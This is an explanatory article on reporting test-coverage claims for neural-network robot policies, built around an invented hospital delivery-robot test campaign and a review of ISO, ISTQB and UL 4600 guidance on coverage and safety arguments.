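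The sample loses its value if the team uses it to repair the policy and then reports results on the same episodes. It also can't make up for a poor guess about the operational distribution. A team preparing to release a general-purpose agent may have no record of what users will ask for, so even a random sample of its own prompts could fail to represent real requests.

Even with a good sample, these estimates count episodes without regard to harm. For a delivery robot, a failure rate of 300 in a million could mean 300 late arrivals or 300 collisions with people, and the 0.4% of episodes with unseen behaviour could be harmless detours or falls down a staircase. Testers have to decide which outcomes matter and estimate a separate upper limit on how often each occurs. For the worst outcomes, 10,000 episodes are usually far too few.

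## What would a defensible coverage claim state?

Suppose a hospital is considering a robot that delivers meals and medicine. The developer has tested the robot's policy in a simulator and reports, "The policy reached 94% coverage with no critical failures." This is true, but the hospital can't tell from it how often the robot might hit someone or what the tests left out. A fuller claim about the same (invented) test campaign would look like this.

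| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Policy and environments | Version 3.2, unchanged during the campaign, on 12 simulated hospital floors with one to six pedestrians who walk normally |
| Criterion | State coverage on a grid of robot speed (10 intervals from −0.5 to 1.5 m/s), distance to the nearest person (10 intervals from 0 to 5 m) and that person's direction (8 intervals of 45°), or 800 cells in all. One visit covers a cell |
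| Denominator | The 500 cells that random driving and four older policies reached in a separate survey of 40,000 episodes |
| Coverage | 470 of those 500 cells (94%), or 59% of the whole grid. The tests entered no other cells, and 61 of the 470 had a visit from only one episode |
| Oracle | Critical failure: touching a person at 0.5 m/s or faster. Minor failure: touching a person more slowly. The oracle checks nothing else |
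| Test generator and budget | 9,000 episodes from a search that keeps settings which reach new cells. It found no critical failures and 14 minor ones |
| Seeded faults | From 20 planted faults, suites chosen for coverage found 12 on average, and random suites with the same simulator time found 9. All 9,000 tests together found 17. The other three depend on the weight of the load, which is not on the grid |
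| Sensitivity | 71% (2,414 of 3,400 cells) with intervals half as wide, and 99% (79 of 80) with intervals twice as wide |
| Uncovered cells | 21 where the robot is moving fast with a person very close, which this policy avoids by braking. Nine where it is reversing towards someone close behind, for which the developer has no explanation |
| Random sample | 3,000 further episodes with routes and times chosen at random from the hospital's delivery records. No critical failures (95% upper limit 0.1%) and one minor failure (upper limit 0.16%) |

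### Which error each part guards against

Naming the policy version stops anyone from applying old results to a new policy. ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, a 2026 course outline from an international body that certifies software testers, says that an updated system typically counts as a new one and needs to be tested again. If the developer retrained the robot to remove its 14 minor failures, every figure in the table would describe a policy the hospital wasn't going to use. Describing the environments similarly limits where the results apply. Because the simulated pedestrians all walk normally, the results don't cover a child who runs at the robot or a visitor who tries to trip it up.

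A defensible claim gives the criterion's exact formula, because two people can use the same name for different measures. For boundary coverage, *DeepGauge* counts the upper and lower limits of each neuron's training range separately and divides by twice the number of neurons, while ISTQB uses the proportion of neurons that leave their range in either direction. If tests push 40 of a network's 100 neurons above their range and none below, boundary coverage is 20% by the *DeepGauge* formula and 40% by ISTQB's.

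The sensitivity figures guard against choosing an interval because it gives high coverage. Depending on the grid, the developer could have reported coverage as low as 71% or as high as 99% from the same test log. A hospital that required 90% would have accepted the results from two of the three grids and rejected the other. Fixing the grid before the campaign also helps, as long as the developer can prove when it was fixed.

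The separate survey keeps the denominator independent of the test log. The survey may still have missed some reachable cells. If all 300 cells it never entered were reachable, coverage would be 59%.

"No critical failures" depends on the limit the developer chooses for a critical contact. With a limit of 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5, some of the 14 minor contacts might have been critical, so the developer should set the limit in advance too. The hospital also needs to know what the oracle doesn't check, because a robot that parks across a fire exit would pass all 12,000 tests.

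Describing the test generator prevents a statistical mistake. A reader told only that 12,000 episodes produced no critical failures might treat them all as a random sample and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.025%. Only the 3,000 random episodes can support an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is 0.1%.

Coverage can rise without the tests getting better at finding faults. To check for this, the developer in this campaign seeded a fault in each of 20 copies of the policy, so that each copy takes a wrong action under one narrow set of conditions. A test found the fault if the altered copy failed it and the original passed.

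Coverage helped find about three more of the 20 planted faults. With only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such faults that the whole campaign would find is wide, from 62% to 97%. The interval also assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones. Someone other than the developer should choose where to put them, so that their locations don't favour the grid. Here the independent choice exposed a weakness in the grid, which doesn't account for the load.

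Supporting this part of the claim also takes the most computing. Running 9,000 tests on each of 20 altered copies takes 20 times as much as running them once on the original.

Listing the uncovered cells keeps readers from assuming that the missing 6% is unimportant. The nine unexplained cells all involve someone close behind a reversing robot, and reversing into someone is a likely way to knock a patient over. The developer can test these cells by starting the robot in those states, or the hospital can forbid it to reverse near people until someone has tested them. The other 21 cells are uncovered because the policy brakes before a person gets close, but that explanation depends on the simulator, where pedestrians never step out suddenly. A real person stepping out of a doorway may leave the robot no time to brake.

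### What the hospital can conclude

| Question | From the one-sentence claim | From the full claim |
|---|---|---|
| How often might the robot hit someone hard? | No limit follows | In fewer than 0.1% of deliveries, with 95% confidence, if real deliveries resemble the simulated ones |
| Would the tests have exposed a fault in the policy? | Unknown | They exposed 17 of 20 planted faults, but missed three that depend on the load |
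| Which situations still need testing? | Unknown | Reversing with someone close behind, different loads, and people who behave unusually |
| Do the results apply to version 3.3? | Unknown, since the claim gives no version | No |

Neither claim shows whether the robot is safe enough. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could average almost one serious collision a day and still be under the 0.1% limit. If the hospital will accept at most one serious collision per 100,000 deliveries, the developer needs about 300,000 random episodes without a critical failure, 100 times as many as it ran, and higher coverage wouldn't reduce that number.

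### What current standards require

*Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC known as TR 29119-11, introduces ways to test a neural network based on its internal workings. Its table of contents lists neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage, followed by a section on how effective these measures are. The report is still in publication, although ISO has closed a review of it.

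A newer ISO/IEC technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, 2025), explains how to apply general software-testing standards to AI and uses each system's risks to identify suitable tests. It has separate sections on common and specialist coverage measures, but the public summary and table of contents give no minimum score for either.

The ISTQB syllabus teaches neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. It recommends them mainly for finding parts of a network that tests haven't reached, and warns that high coverage doesn't guarantee the network will handle real-world variation. Its section on coverage sets no threshold and notes that few commercial tools support these measures. Testers should also use other methods, such as adversarial testing.

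The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 instead addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Coverage is of limited help with the unknown ones because nobody can list them in a coverage domain. Random samples of real use are more likely to include something nobody expected. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO 21448 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to contain a coverage threshold for them.

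ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one document to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the AI is safe enough. The section on deriving safety requirements covers designing metrics and thresholds, which suggests developers choose their own.

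*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists validating the quality and coverage of training and test data among the activities ISO/PAS 8800 requires. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that developers should derive safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space. That definition could also supply a coverage domain written before the developer sees any test results.

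UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, said the first edition set no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced what appears to be the latest edition, which sets no fixed number of road-testing miles. According to UL, a related testing company, the developer must argue that the mix of analysis, simulation and road tests is sufficient, both for the original vehicle and for each software update.

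The publishers' public summaries of these documents include no coverage threshold for learned components and no counterpart to aviation's MC/DC requirement for conventional code. A developer who reports 94% coverage therefore can't point to a standard that makes 94% enough, and has to justify the figure independently.

### Where coverage fits in a safety argument

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) observes that ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all presuppose the same structure, which consists of hazards, requirements, metrics and evidence that a reader can trace from one to the next. For the hospital robot, it might look like this:

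- **Hazard:** the robot knocks a patient over.
- **Requirement:** it touches a person at 0.5 m/s or faster in at most one delivery in 100,000.
- **Metric:** critical contacts per delivery in a random sample.
- **Evidence:** the log of that sample.

This chain works without coverage. To include coverage, the developer has to add a second requirement, for example that the tests enter every reachable combination of speed, distance and direction. The hospital can then reasonably ask why meeting this requirement makes the robot safer, and the developer needs an answer beyond the coverage percentage.

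A coverage claim could follow the example argument in an annex of an August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, in which the developer separately supports an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. In the hospital case, the developer assumes that simulated pedestrians move like real ones, which video from the corridors could help to check. The inference is that a campaign with high coverage on this grid would have exposed most dangerous faults, and the planted faults support it. The evidence is the test log, and the hospital needs some assurance that it is accurate and comes from version 3.2. The one-sentence claim doesn't support the assumption, the inference or the evidence.

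The chain also requires someone to have set the target of one in 100,000. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already converted the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. It argues that this hasn't happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. Without such a target, even a sound upper limit such as 0.1% can't show that a policy is acceptable.

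### Can coverage be evidence of safety?

Some testers think coverage is useful only for showing what the tests missed. They reason that an empty cell proves no test went there, but the next visit to a cell may fail even if earlier visits passed. ISTQB's advice is close to this position, though it doesn't rule out other uses.

Others think that a validated criterion can support a positive safety argument. They are right in one case, where a developer can check every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method in which the developer restricts a network to a finite set of allowed inputs, runs it on all of them, compares the outputs with a formal ground truth and corrects every discrepancy. The paper presents this as exhaustive verification that could meet certification objectives. Full coverage then means that every allowed input has been checked, so if the ground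 truth is right, the safety argument does not have to assume that similar inputs give similar results.

The method needs a manageable number of inputs and a correct answer for each. If the tester rounds MountainCar's position and velocity to 1,000 values each, the policy has only a million possible observations, which is manageable. But these observations don't each have a correct answer, because whether a push is right depends on the pushes that follow.

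The tester could instead run an episode from each of the million states, which would take about 12 days at one second per episode. Even this wouldn't prove the policy correct. The car could occupy other starting states between the tested ones, even if its observations are rounded, and the policy could fail from one of them.

For most policies, the positive case for coverage rests on experiments, which give it limited support. In a separate study from the retraining experiment described earlier, Yan et al. (2020) found that structural criteria, which look inside a deep neural network, and non-structural ones complement each other. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some neuron criteria usefully measure how comprehensive a test set is but aren't robust enough. Guo and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, still list the link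 between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. These results are too limited for a developer to treat a published criterion's score as evidence of safety without first validating the criterion on the kind of policy being tested.

To establish that high coverage is evidence of safety in general, supporters would need to show that test suites above a stated level of coverage miss few faults, including in policies that were not used to choose that level. They would also need to show that coverage adds evidence beyond what a random sample provides. Suppose 20 policies each pass 3,000 random episodes, and ten of them also pass a campaign with high coverage while the other ten pass an equally long one with low coverage. If coverage is evidence of safety, the first ten should fail less often in use. The difference might appear only when conditions change, such as when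 the hospital opens a new ward, because the random sample came from the old conditions.

Sceptics would also need evidence, from experiments large enough to rule out a useful link between coverage and faults. They prefer to use coverage to find gaps in testing, which assumes that the gaps are worth filling. If they are, 1,000 extra tests aimed at uncovered cells should expose more new faults than 1,000 chosen at random. Otherwise, the developer would do better to run a larger random sample, which would at least tighten the limit on the failure rate.
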